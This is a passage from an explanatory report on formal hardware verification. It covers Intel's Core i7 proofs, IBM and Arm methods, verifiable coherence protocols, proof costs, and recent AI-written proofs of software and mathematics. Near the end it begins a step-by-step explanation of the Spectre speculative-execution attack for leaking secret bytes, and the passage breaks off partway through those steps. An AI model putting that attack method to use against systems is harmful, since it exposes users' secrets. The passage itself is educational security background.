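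The environment assumptions concerned parts of the chip that the team did not verify. A tool turned each assumption into a small monitor that ran during simulations of the whole chip and reported any violation. The simulations showed that many assumptions were wrong or too strict. The proofs therefore depended on assumptions that were checked by testing.

The team also proved that each operation receives the right data when it takes its input directly from an earlier one, and that stored values do not change unless an instruction changes them. The team did most of this last part only after Intel had sent the first version of the design to the factory. Because the design changed constantly, the team reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

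Intel dropped coverage-driven testing for the cluster entirely. In this method, engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and run random inputs until nearly all of them have occurred, hoping to also trigger situations they did not think of. Kaivola and colleagues argue that adding some proofs to such testing saves little work, because engineers still have to exercise a feature they have proved correct, as doing so may expose errors elsewhere. Proof replaces testing only if it covers everything the tests would have covered. Intel still ran some simulations, mainly in the early stages and where proofs were late. A few bugs still reached the manufactured chip, though fewer than from any other cluster.

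### Why arithmetic came first

Engineers continued to rely mainly on simulation to check the rest of the Core i7, including the front end, which fetches and decodes instructions, the out-of-order cluster, which decides when each microinstruction runs, and the memory cluster. They also simulated the whole chip to test whether the clusters worked together.

Symbolic simulation suits arithmetic units because they are self-contained pipelines. Data passes through a series of stages and leaves after a known number of cycles, so the simulator has to cover only those cycles, and what the chip did before hardly matters. Control logic has feedback, so its behavior depends on what it did many cycles ago, and a simulation of fixed length can't cover that. Verifying it requires an invariant, or a tool for properties that extend over unlimited time. Schubert writes that in the Pentium 4 era, such tools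 could handle only a few hundred inputs and storage elements at once. For one scheduling circuit, engineers had to split the proof into hundreds of smaller claims, and even then they could show only that the circuit would pick some waiting instruction. A more powerful method later let them prove that it picks the oldest.

IBM spread its efforts more widely. *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* (Paruthi, 2010) describes its work on the POWER7, an eight-core server processor. Designers and specialists proved properties of small blocks, such as the circuits that correct memory errors or decide which data to drop from a full cache. They checked the floating-point unit against a reference model. For system-wide questions, such as whether several chips could end up waiting for each other forever, engineers analyzed simplified models rather than the design itself. They found hundreds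 of bugs through formal verification, but also continued to run simulations, often with the same checks and assumptions.

Arm looked for errors in how instructions interact. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes one that its engineers found in a processor before release, in which an instruction read its input from the wrong place. The error required a particular sequence of at least five instructions, aligned in a particular way and including a conditional instruction whose condition was false. Arm's verification tool found it after two minutes. The tool considers every possible sequence of instructions up to some length and checks whether the last instruction changes the processor's registers as Arm's manual prescribes.

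Arm used the method on eight processors and found bugs in all of them. The method checks every sequence up to the chosen length, so it can miss a bug that needs a longer one. Reid and colleagues note that a proof for all lengths would require invariants. They check the logic that connects the floating-point and memory units to the rest of the processor, but leave the insides of those units to other methods.

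### A specification that already existed

All these projects had the advantage of an existing specification of correct behaviour. Every processor family has an instruction set, which lists the commands that programs can use and defines the effect of each one. Software companies depend on it, so the chip maker has to write it down and keep new chips compatible with it. An international standard, IEEE 754, defines the correct results of floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable document for recognising a pedestrian, which was Seshia and colleagues' example of a task without a specification.

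Arm took the most direct advantage of this. Its manual for the larger of two processor families runs to over 2,500 pages and defines 1,280 instruction encodings. Reid and colleagues built tools that automatically translate the manuals into a form that a verification tool can read. Because a manual can contain mistakes, Arm first ran the translated specification through its usual processor test suite, which amounts to billions of instructions. These proofs therefore also relied on testing, in this case to establish that the specification was right.

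Kaivola and colleagues could start from a two-volume manual of Intel's instructions, but it describes only what programmers can see. Many internal microinstructions have no counterpart in the manual and little documentation. The manual also sometimes leaves a result undefined when existing software relies on what earlier chips did, so the real requirement is stricter than the written one.

A complex instruction such as cosine runs as a microcode program, so correct microinstructions do not guarantee a correct cosine. In *Microcode Verification* (2014), Davis, Slobodova and Swords proved properties of such programs at Centaur Technology, a smaller maker of Intel-compatible processors. They described each microinstruction with the same specifications that the company had used to verify the hardware, so the two sets of results fitted together where hardware proofs existed. Parts of their model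 had no such proofs to support them.

The easiest specification to get is an earlier version of the same design. Engineers often change a circuit to make it faster or save power, without meaning to change what it does. An equivalence checker proves that the old and new versions give the same outputs for the same inputs, and nobody has to write down what those outputs should be. IBM's designers used one throughout the POWER7 project, so they no longer had to repeat long simulations after each such change. If the old version is wrong, a new version that passes the check is wrong in the same way.

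### From research project to routine

Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, reports that by then every Intel design went through full equivalence checking before manufacture, and that any design engineer could run it. Intel also routinely proved that all the microinstructions in the execution cluster, by then more than 3,000, were correct. Proof remained the main verification method for that cluster before the first chips arrived.

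Progress was slower for control logic, which Seger lists as still difficult to specify accurately. Seger adds that the capacity of the tools was growing more slowly than the designs. Arm used proof selectively on the Cortex-A77, a later high-end processor. Agrawal's *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU* describes how engineers applied it to one new and critical part of the instruction-fetch unit, in addition to their existing methods. Chips had also come to contain many cores and a lot of built-in software, which O'Leary (2009), in *Theorem Proving in Intel Hardware Design*, already considered a much harder problem than the processors of 1999. Six years later, Seger still called verifying systems that mix hardware and software a major research problem.

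## Did chip designers restrict their designs to make proofs possible?

Chip designers follow strict rules that make it easy to check that signals arrive in time, that a tester can reach the inside of the finished chip, and that two descriptions of a circuit agree. They have rarely accepted such rules for functional correctness, which means that the chip computes the right results. Researchers have designed processors and protocols to make functional correctness easier to prove and have measured the trade-offs, but there is little evidence that commercial chips use these designs.

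### A common clock

A logic gate takes time to respond, so a circuit's outputs can pass through wrong values before they settle. If gates feed back into each other freely, the final result can depend on which signal arrives first, so an engineer has to consider every possible order of events.

Synchronous design avoids this by requiring every loop in the circuit to pass through a register, a storage cell that takes a new value only when a shared clock ticks. The gates can then settle in any order, as long as they all settle before the next tick.

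Suppose the registers deliver their values 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) after a tick. Gate A reads only registers and takes 100 picoseconds, so its output is ready at 150. Gate B reads A and a register and takes 80, so its output is ready at 230. Gate C reads A and B and takes 90, so its output is ready at 320. The register that stores C's output needs a steady value for the 30 picoseconds before the next tick. The ticks must therefore be at least 350 picoseconds apart, which allows about 2.86 billion ticks a second.

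At each gate, a program takes the latest input time and adds the gate's delay. If a signal passes through 20 stages that each offer two routes, there are over a million possible paths, but the program still computes only one time per gate. A similar calculation for the shortest paths checks that new values don't arrive before the registers have finished storing the old ones. The result holds for any data, provided the real delays stay within the limits in the model. Heat, low voltage and small manufacturing differences affect delays, so engineers add a margin.

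The check is sound, but it can reject a circuit that would work, because data may never use the longest path. Designers also have to give up loops of gates that contain no register. The whole circuit must wait for its slowest path, and the clock uses power even when no data changes. Signals from a part with a different clock need special circuits, and the longest-path check doesn't cover them.

A clock helps with functional proofs too, because the engineer can describe the circuit as a series of states, one per tick. Lungu's *Verification-Aware Processor Design* (2009) traces the idea of "design for verifiability" to a paper by Milne. Milne proposed adding storage cells to a circuit because this leaves fewer possible states than in an unclocked design.

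### Scan chains

A correctly designed chip can still be manufactured with a broken wire, so the manufacturer tests every chip. Unless the chip has special provisions for testing, the tester can reach its internal circuits only through its normal inputs and outputs. If a defect shows only when a 32-bit counter is at its maximum, the tester may have to wait for about 4.3 billion ticks.

*A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (Eichelberger and Williams, IBM, 1977) describes design rules that solve this problem. Every storage cell gets a second input, which connects it to the previous cell in a long chain. The tester shifts any pattern into the chain in test mode, lets the circuit run normally for one tick, then shifts the result out. Filling the counter now takes 32 ticks, plus one for every other cell in the chain. The tester can set and read every cell by construction, whatever the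 circuit computes. Engineers looking for good tests therefore need to consider only the logic between registers, not long sequences of ticks.

The rules forbid storage cells outside the chain and clocks that the tester cannot control. They also require that the value a circuit settles on not depend on the delays of its gates and wires. The chain adds circuitry to every cell, slows the chip a little, uses a few pins and takes time to shift the patterns through. Chip makers widely adopted scan design despite these drawbacks. But the tests compare each chip with its design, so a chip that reproduces a design error passes.

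### Matching registers

Equivalence checking, which Intel and IBM used routinely, also depends on a restriction. Designers give each register in one description of a circuit a counterpart in the other. Without this matching, the checker would have to search the combined states of both circuits. Two circuits with 100 registers each have 2²⁰⁰ combined states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is far too many to search. With it, the checker assumes that matching registers hold the same values now, and proves for each pair that they will hold the same values after the next tick. If the registers also match at the start, their agreement is an invariant, and proving it takes 100 separate comparisons of logic formulas. Kaivola and colleagues report that Intel uses formal equivalence checking to connect its register-transfer descriptions to the circuit schematics.

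In its basic form, the method rules out some useful changes. Suppose one pipeline stage takes 400 picoseconds and the next takes 300. Moving a 50-picosecond gate across the register between them would shorten the clock period from 400 picoseconds to 350, but the register would then hold a different value from its counterpart. A designer also cannot use two registers to store four possible states in one description and four registers in the other. More elaborate tools can handle some of these changes, with more effort.

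Malik (2008), in *Hardware Verification*, reports that equivalence checking was widely used, while theorem proving and general property checking were not. Malik attributes this to functional specifications still being largely in natural language, which meant people had to relate them to the register-transfer description by hand. Equivalence checking avoids this manual step because both of its inputs are already formal.

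### Code that is "almost wrong"

None of these rules ensures that a chip divides correctly. The Pentium's faulty division table could pass all three checks, because none of them compares the design with the rules of arithmetic.

Kaivola and colleagues write that formal verification often had little influence on design decisions at Intel. Designers used what they knew about their code's operating conditions to optimise it, often until it was "almost wrong". For example, suppose a circuit must pass on one of two numbers, each selected by its own signal. If the rest of the chip never turns on both signals at once, the designer can leave out the logic for that case. This makes the circuit smaller and faster, but if both signals are ever on, it outputs a meaningless mixture. A proof about this circuit needs the condition that the signals are never on together, and someone has to find and justify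 that condition. The Core i7 team's success shows that engineers can verify a large arithmetic component without restricting its designers, if they are willing to do this work.

Some engineers have asked designers to make proofs easier. *Design Guidelines for Formal Verification*, by Sullerey, draws on experience at the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, in particular an Ethernet switch project in which ease of formal verification was a key design criterion. One guideline is to give each block a single job. A circuit that reads incoming data packets must also discard packets that are too short and repair those with missing start or end markers. If one block does all of this, a claim about the markers depends on every packet format. Sullerey recommends three blocks in a row, so that the last one receives only clean packets and can be verified on that assumption. The proof about each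 earlier block then justifies the assumption used to verify the next.

Sullerey also shows that a larger circuit can be easier to verify. Instructions from the same program thread can affect each other when they are in a pipeline together. Several copies of a pipeline that holds at most one instruction per thread need many more gates but are easier to verify. For a scheduler that serves 4,096 clients, Sullerey suggests verifying a scaled-down version first. A proof for the small version is useful evidence about the full-size scheduler, but it applies to that scheduler only if someone also shows that size makes no difference.

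### What makes a processor hard to verify?

Lungu, working with Daniel Sorin at Duke University, measured how much particular design choices matter. The test case was a small processor with a five-stage pipeline and four kinds of instruction. Lungu proved that it gives the same results as a much simpler processor that finishes one instruction at a time and has no cache. The proof covered 13 properties, and for each one Lungu recorded how many variables the tool had to track and how many nodes its decision diagrams needed.

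One experiment varied the cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. An item can go anywhere in a fully associative cache, but its address limits it to a few places in a set-associative cache and to one place in a direct-mapped cache. To prove that a load instruction returns the right value, the tool needed 75,763 nodes for the fully associative cache, 102,658 for the set-associative one and 136,894 for the direct-mapped one. The number of entries made no difference. The fully associative cache needed the fewest nodes because its places are interchangeable, so the tool can treat many situations as the same.

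A fully associative cache has to compare an address with all its entries, which makes it slower and uses more power. Lungu concedes that large ones are impractical and that the result may matter only for smaller buffers. A related rule would require a processor's first- and second-level caches to divide addresses in the same way. If the first-level cache holds 8 kilobytes and allows four places per item, a 2-megabyte second-level cache would have to allow 1,024 places per item, which Lungu calls prohibitive.

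Pipeline depth had a larger effect. For the same property, the tool had to track 30 variables with four stages, 41 with five and 52 with six. Adding the sixth stage increased the number of nodes from 102,658 to 496,682. Lungu therefore recommends short pipelines. Each stage then has more to do, which lengthens the longest path and slows the clock. Lungu did not measure the slowdown but suggests that several cores with short pipelines would be easier to verify than one core with a very long pipeline, like the Pentium 4's.

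Specialised arithmetic units were no harder to verify than identical ones, although Lungu had expected them to be. Replacing one type of unit with three, each for its own kind of instruction, raised the number of variables from 28 to 30 and slightly reduced the number of nodes. The tool could treat each kind of instruction as a separate case. It also treated the arithmetic as a black box that always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the experiment did not test how hard it is to prove that a unit multiplies correctly. Shortcuts that pass results directly between pipeline stages made no significant difference either, although architects had long considered them a major source of complexity. Designers evidently cannot rely on intuition to decide which restrictions are worthwhile.

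The clearest trade-off was in power management. Lungu modelled a controller that keeps a multi-core chip within a power budget by adjusting each core's voltage and clock frequency. A controller for two cores performed better than a controller for one, because one core can use power that the other doesn't need. Adding a third core brought almost no further gain but steeply increased the number of states to check. Lungu recommends one controller for each small cluster of cores, which gives up very little performance. Because the model was deliberately simple, assuming for example that performance rises in proportion to clock frequency, engineers would still need detailed simulations.

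### One proof for any number of cores

The growth in states is worst in cache coherence. Each core in a multi-core chip has its own cache, so several cores can hold copies of the same data. A coherence protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages so that, at any time, either one core may write to a piece of data or several may read it. Messages can overlap in many ways, and each additional cache multiplies the possibilities.

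*The Open-Source BlackParrot-BedRock Cache Coherence System* (Wyse, 2025) describes BedRock, a protocol that handles only one request at a time for each group of memory blocks. The protocol therefore has none of the many transient states that data can be in under a conventional protocol while messages about it are on their way. Wyse compared how long the same tool took to check each kind of protocol.

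| Number of caches | BedRock | Conventional protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 seconds | 19.9 seconds |
| 5 | 47 seconds | 10.4 minutes |
| 6 | 8.9 minutes | 9.9 hours |
| 8 | 15.2 hours | 175 days (estimate) |

The restriction means that BedRock handles fewer requests in parallel, and it needs an extra type of message and four networks to carry messages instead of the conventional three. Verification time still rises about a hundredfold between six and eight caches, so the restriction only postpones the problem. *Neat* (2021) presents a protocol that also avoids transient states, by having each core discard its own possibly outdated copies instead of waiting for a message that tells it to. The evaluation found that performance and energy use were comparable to a conventional protocol's and that verification took less effort.

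A proof that covers systems of every size at once needs a design that repeats itself. In *Fractal Coherence*, Zhang, Lebeck and Sorin (2010) propose protocols in which a large group of caches behaves, from the outside, like a smaller one. Engineers verify the smallest system completely and prove this equivalence, which extends the result to any number of cores by induction.

This requirement rules out two common ways to save time, according to *Fractal++* (Voskuilen and Vijaykumar, 2014). Groups cannot send data directly to each other, and the protocol must cancel outdated copies partly one after another instead of all at once. In simulations of 32 cores, the best earlier fractal protocol performed 8% worse than a conventional one on average and up to 26% worse. When the cores were spread over four chips, the figures were 12% and 34%. *High-performance fractal coherence* (2014) reports an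 improved version of Zhang and colleagues' original protocol that was 57% faster than the original with 16 cores and came within 3% of a conventional protocol, although Zhang and colleagues had described the original as comparable in performance to conventional protocols. Voskuilen and Vijaykumar's design also performed nearly as well as a conventional protocol. Much of the original slowdown therefore came from the particular design and not from the requirement that one proof cover every size.

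*Verifiable Hierarchical Protocols with Network Invariants on Parametric Systems* (Matthews, Bingham and Sorin, 2016) turns the idea into a general framework called Neo. A Neo system is a tree with caches as its leaves. Designers have to prove that a group made up of one node and any number of caches directly below it is safe, and that the group's parent cannot distinguish the group from a single cache. The proof for larger trees then replaces the lowest groups with single caches, level by level, until only one level is left.

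In Matthews and colleagues' example protocol, each node keeps a summary of what its group may do. If the group may only read some data and one of its caches needs to write, the node obtains exclusive permission for the whole group, withdraws the other caches' copies and then lets that cache write. To the rest of the system, this looks like a single cache switching from reading to writing. An automatic tool proved both facts, so the protocol is safe for trees of any depth and width. But they adapted a simple textbook-style protocol, and they list features of industrial protocols, such as forwarding requests and tolerating out-of-order messages, as future work.

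Trees do not help if a designer adds more cores at the same level. For that case, *PVCoherence* (Zhang, Bingham and colleagues, 2014) gives guidelines for making a protocol suitable for an existing, mostly automated method of proof that covers any number of cores. *Scalably Verifiable Cache Coherence* (Zhang, 2013) reports that neither approach reduced performance in experiments. Voskuilen and Vijaykumar judged fractal protocols less favourably.

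### Hardware written inside a proof assistant

Designers can also write the hardware and its proof in the same system. *Kami* (Choi, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2017) presents a library for Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Designers describe a circuit as modules with rules for changing their state. They prove each module correct against a simpler description, and can then use that description in proofs about the rest of the system. Software translates the verified design into a form that can run on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can configure to act as almost any digital circuit.

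Choi and colleagues used Kami to verify a family of processors with any number of pipelined cores and coherent shared memory. Unlike the Core i7 proofs, their work covered the cores and the memory system in a single theorem. But the processors supported only the basic integer instructions of RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, and so had no floating-point arithmetic. People also had to guide the proofs. The translation software and the tools that configure the chip belong to the trusted base unless someone verifies them too.

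*Hemiola* (Choi, Chlipala and Arvind, 2022), a later framework for Coq, builds a property into its language for coherence protocols that are arranged as trees. According to MIT CSAIL's *Hemiola* page, every protocol in this language is serialisable by construction, so requests may overlap but the result is always the same as if they had happened one at a time. BedRock makes requests wait to reduce the number of cases, whereas Hemiola lets them overlap and still allows most of the difficult proofs to assume that they don't. Hemiola's language is therefore a design subspace in the strict sense, although designers still have to prove coherence itself for each protocol.

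There is little evidence of commercial use. awesome.facts.dev's *kami* page lists repositories from SiFive, which designs RISC-V processors, for a version of Kami and for processors verified with Coq. These show that a commercial designer worked with the method, but not that it sold a chip made this way. The fractal protocols were tested in simulation, and BedRock belongs to an open-source research processor. *Design and Verification of a Multichip Coherence Protocol*, by Ikram, Akkawi and colleagues, describes how the chip maker Cavium used formal tools throughout the development of a protocol for connecting several chips. The tools found errors and missing features, but Cavium used them to verify the protocol alongside ordinary design and simulation, much as Intel and IBM did.

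## What did the proofs cost, and how far has AI lowered the price?

Intel verified the Core i7's execution cluster without restricting its designers. According to Kaivola and colleagues, this took about twenty person-years of labour, with five to eight people working on it at any time. Testing such a cluster in the usual way takes a team of about the same size or slightly smaller. Intel typically put more than 500 engineers on a new processor design for two to three years, so the proofs took less than 2% of the labour. At an assumed $300,000 per engineer per year, they cost about $6 million, whereas the Pentium division bug cost Intel $475 million. But the twenty person-years do not include the work on several earlier projects, whose code, methods and experience the team built on.

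Checking a chip is expensive even without proofs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification of every kind takes up 60–70% of the cost and schedule of chip development. At its peak, an average project has over 14 verification engineers and about 12 design engineers, and the design engineers also spend half their time on verification. Most of this work is still simulation. Even an expensive proof can therefore be worthwhile if it replaces some of the spending on testing.

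The usual comparison from software is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof also took 20 person-years. It has 200,000 lines and covers 8,700 lines of C, so each line of C took about half a working day to verify. A cluster in an Intel processor usually has a few hundred thousand lines of hardware description, so Intel verified far more code with the same labour. Lines of C and hardware description are not equivalent, but automation probably explains much of the difference. Intel's symbolic simulator did most of the reasoning about each microinstruction, whereas people wrote the seL4 proof step by step.

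### Why a little proof pays badly

Before the Core i7, Intel mostly added proofs to a full programme of testing. Kaivola and colleagues explain why this seemed a poor investment. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs first and is credited with them. The few that remain are in remote corners of the design, so a small proof effort finds nothing new, and even a very thorough one finds only a few bugs at high cost. The company can't test less, because engineers still have to exercise the proved features. If testing takes six people and proof takes another six, the company pays for twelve until it drops the tests.

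Proofs can replace the tests only if they are as thorough and are ready while the design is still changing. Engineers often complained that formal verification was late, and Kaivola and colleagues think delays are unavoidable when a team has to solve a research problem before it can verify anything. A proof team that starts from nothing is also at a disadvantage because testers can reuse material from earlier projects.

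The Core i7 team had "recipes", strategies that had already worked for certain kinds of circuit. Kaivola and colleagues conclude that proof costs about as much as thorough testing where such recipes exist. The choice then depends on how much risk a company will accept, since proof can cover every case but makes the project less predictable. The team found the work considerably easier to repeat on later processors.

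### What the labour went into

The engineers spent much of their effort writing specifications for the 2,700 microinstructions. When the tool reported a mismatch, they had to work out whether the circuit or the specification was wrong, or whether the proof needed another assumption about the rest of the chip. They then changed the specification or added the assumption and tried the proof again, until it succeeded or they found a design error.

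Most microinstructions needed only direct symbolic simulation. The engineers had to split the proof into cases for floating-point addition, and break the calculation into stages for multiplication, division and square roots. Sometimes a decision diagram grew too large and someone had to find out why. Kaivola and colleagues describe this and the search for invariants as the team's two hardest problems.

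The proofs also needed upkeep as the design changed. The nightly reruns caught most of the new design errors, and the weekly ones caught the rest. The reruns used only a fraction of the computing time that routine simulation would have needed. The larger burden fell on the team, which put significant effort into organising its proof code so that it would keep working after changes and be usable for the next processor.

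### Turning tests into proofs

AI does a growing share of this work, at least for software. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new. Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own, but an expert still had to manage the project.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes generated inputs, many of them malformed, to a library and checks for crashes. Fuzz tests are good at finding common errors, but only about one random input in four billion triggers an error that requires four particular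 bytes to have the right values.

A fuzz test checks a program against the expectation that it will finish normally whatever the input, and the project turned that expectation into a theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 tests, Claude had to prove that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs under that size has more than 150 million digits.

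Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), and Rocq's small core checked them. The theorems are about compiled programs, so the trusted base includes a model of the machine but not the compiler. The model covers a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and the relevant behaviour of Linux. Each program runs as a single thread and contains all the library code it needs.

The work took a few weeks, and nobody has to read the resulting proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines.

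According to OpenNET, Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In Intel's experience, adding thorough proof to thorough testing found only a few more bugs. Proof may have found more here because open-source libraries are less well tested than Intel's processors, but the cost of being thorough, which was Intel's objection, has also fallen.

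The theorem shows only that a library does not crash when it is compiled for one kind of processor and called in the ways the fuzz test calls it. A library that misread every file without crashing would still satisfy the theorem. Some programs met the specification only after Claude had patched them, and Claude failed to prove others. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the programs Claude failed to prove, together with the trusted parts and the proofs for programs that needed no changes. The comparison with seL4 needs care because seL4 was proved to do what its specification requires, which is a far stronger property than not crashing.

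Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method. OpenNET reports that the proof shows the code conforms to the published standard for the format.

### Other programs, and a theorem

Google DeepMind announced a comparable result in November 2026. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The agents wrote over three million lines of proof in Lean, a system similar to Rocq. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the figure at about 6.5 million lines and says the proof covers a small program built around Signal's code for one-to-one sessions and messages, but not the rest of Signal's library.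 Security is a more demanding property than freedom from crashes, because a coding error can undermine the security of a sound protocol without crashing the program.

Intel and AMD's x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V ones, but the x86 instruction set is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a compiled x86 program under Linux. Zellic and V12 produced the proof using frontier models and guidance from human experts, and they now want to turn the result into a reusable method.

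Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the clearest figure for the computation that machine-checked proofs need, although it concerns pure mathematics. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to spend years translating it into a form that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a researcher about which part to tackle next. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces), or roughly 460 per line.

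Estimates of the labour saved are rougher. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a payment network accepts can cover its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company writes that it would not be surprised if agents could now do over 95% of the work, which would leave about one working day. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification for translating material from Rocq into Lean. Every translation has to meet the same requirement, that it match the original, so people could write one program to generate all the specifications, and their effort did not grow with the number of tasks the AI completed.

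### Hardware designs

Automatic tools already did much of the proving for circuits before language models existed, so AI mostly helps with the work around those tools. Zheng and colleagues survey systems that write assertions and tests, locate bugs and repair designs, while simulators and formal tools provide the evidence that the designs are correct. In hardware, an assertion is a short formal property, such as "every request gets a reply within four clock ticks". An early system, nl2sva, translated English sentences into assertions and used feedback from a formal tool to correct them, but it needed a lot of human help. AssertLLM divides the task among several language models and writes assertions from the specification before designers have written the circuit. Keles also names the startup Harmonic, which uses AI to verify hardware designs and C programs.

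A generated assertion has to be valid code, express the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals at the right ticks. A tool will reject invalid code, but it can miss the other errors. For example, if the language model uses a signal that never turns on in place of the request signal, the assertion never requires a reply, so it holds on every run and the tool reports a successful proof.

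AI should be able to help more with finding invariants, such as the 800 conditions for the Core i7, than with specifying undocumented microinstructions. A tool can check whether proposed conditions form an invariant, so a wrong guess wastes only computing time. A specification can't be checked this way because someone first has to find out what Intel's designers and existing software need the microinstruction to do.

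### What is still expensive

A formal proof gives an AI system an unusually clear target because a checker accepts or rejects every attempt, but specifications have no such checker. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modelling systems and choosing the right assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the other projects support it. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had a one-line statement that mathematicians had agreed on for centuries, and a program could compare their version with the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The fuzz tests, the zlib standard and Theorem's translation tasks also supplied a specification or an easy way to generate one. Chip makers already have a specification when they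 check a new version of a circuit against the old one.

Tolmach and Klaus discuss an example in which the AI had to supply more itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise a software package that Anthropic publishes, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. They consider this a good way to find errors, because formalising code forces one to state its assumptions. But it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof only shows that the AI's model of the code meets the specification the AI wrote.

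Someone also has to check that the model matches the real program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. One function, for example, counts the numbers between two limits at a given step size. It uses machine arithmetic, which starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the copy has to do the same, or every proof would be about a different function. The agents therefore compare each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they prove anything, much as Arm tested its translated manuals. A second agent then reviews the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

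Keles points out that a failed test gives people a concrete bug to examine, whereas a proof is a claim about all inputs that a mistake in a definition, the model or the checker can invalidate. Proving properties of compiled programs removes the need to trust compilers and programming languages, but not the models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles still considers huge. Experts spent years reviewing seL4 and building on it, and people still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine with the same care.

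These results support one part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which an untrusted AI writes proofs and a small program checks them. But all of the proofs, including the many that Claude and Gemini wrote, concern conventional code, circuits or mathematics, not the weights of those models. When conventional code stays within its memory, it does so for a reason that a prover can find, such as an earlier line that checks a length against a limit. Nobody writes such lines into a trained network, so cheaper proof search may achieve much less there. Most of what people want from a language model also has no specification from which a proof could start.

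## What went wrong in chips despite verification?

A chip can fail even though every proof about it is valid. Engineers may have proved that it meets the wrong specification, or sent it to the factory before they finished the proofs. The specification may leave out something that turns out to matter, such as how long an operation takes. The physical chip may also behave differently from the design the proofs describe.

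### The bugs that the Core i7 proofs missed

Kaivola and colleagues list five design errors in the Core i7's execution cluster that their proofs did not catch. Tests of the whole chip found two of them before manufacture. Engineers found the other three, called escaped bugs, only in the manufactured chip, and Intel had to fix them before it could start production.

Three of the five errors got past the proofs because the specification was wrong. One of these affected instructions that store a floating-point number and take their data directly from an earlier integer operation. If the data had the bit pattern of negative infinity, the cluster signalled an event incorrectly. The specification treated this signal as a "don't care", so the proof accepted any value for it.

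Another error raised the flag that marks a result as inexact, even when the result was exact. The circuit and the specification both contained material from an earlier project and lacked a later change that Intel had meant to make, so they agreed and the proof succeeded.

In the remaining case, the execution cluster correctly followed a protocol that was itself wrong. The execution cluster calculates memory addresses and the memory cluster fetches the data, so the two exchange signals according to an internal protocol. If a program loads a descriptor (an entry that describes a region of memory) from an address range that crosses the limit of what the processor accepts, the processor must stop the program and report a fault. Intel's instruction set required a "stack segment" fault here, but the chip reported a "general protection" fault. The team had proved that the execution cluster obeyed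 the protocol, but not that obeying it produced the behavior the instruction set required. Melo and colleagues' argument about assembling AI from safe parts has a similar gap.

The other two errors were in control logic that the team had not yet verified. It was still working out its methods for control logic while doing the proofs. Each Core i7 core runs two program threads at once and records whether each is in 64-bit mode. In one error, if both threads updated this record at the same moment, the cluster stored one thread's value for both. In the other, reading certain built-in constants could corrupt the result of the next comparison.

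Kaivola and colleagues conclude that none of the bugs they missed was due to a failure in their methodology. This is fair in that none of the theorems was false. But the specification is part of the trusted base, and most of the missed errors were there. They think an automatic comparison with the reference model from Intel's simulations would probably have exposed at least two of the wrong specifications.

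### Correct results that leak secrets

Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, works on chips that calculate everything correctly. It exploits speculative execution, in which the processor guesses which way a program will go at a branch and carries on without waiting to find out. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results and starts again from the branch.

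Suppose a program contains the following instruction, where A and B are tables in memory:

if i < length, read A[i], then read B[64 × A[i]].

The check is supposed to stop anyone from reading beyond the end of A. An attacker who can choose i and read B gets around it as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of i. The branch predictor, a circuit that records how earlier branches went, comes to expect that the check will succeed.
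2. The attacker then chooses an i so large that A[i] lies outside the table, at the address of a secret byte. The attacker also makes sure that "length" is not in the cache, so the processor needs a few hundred clock cycles to fetch it.
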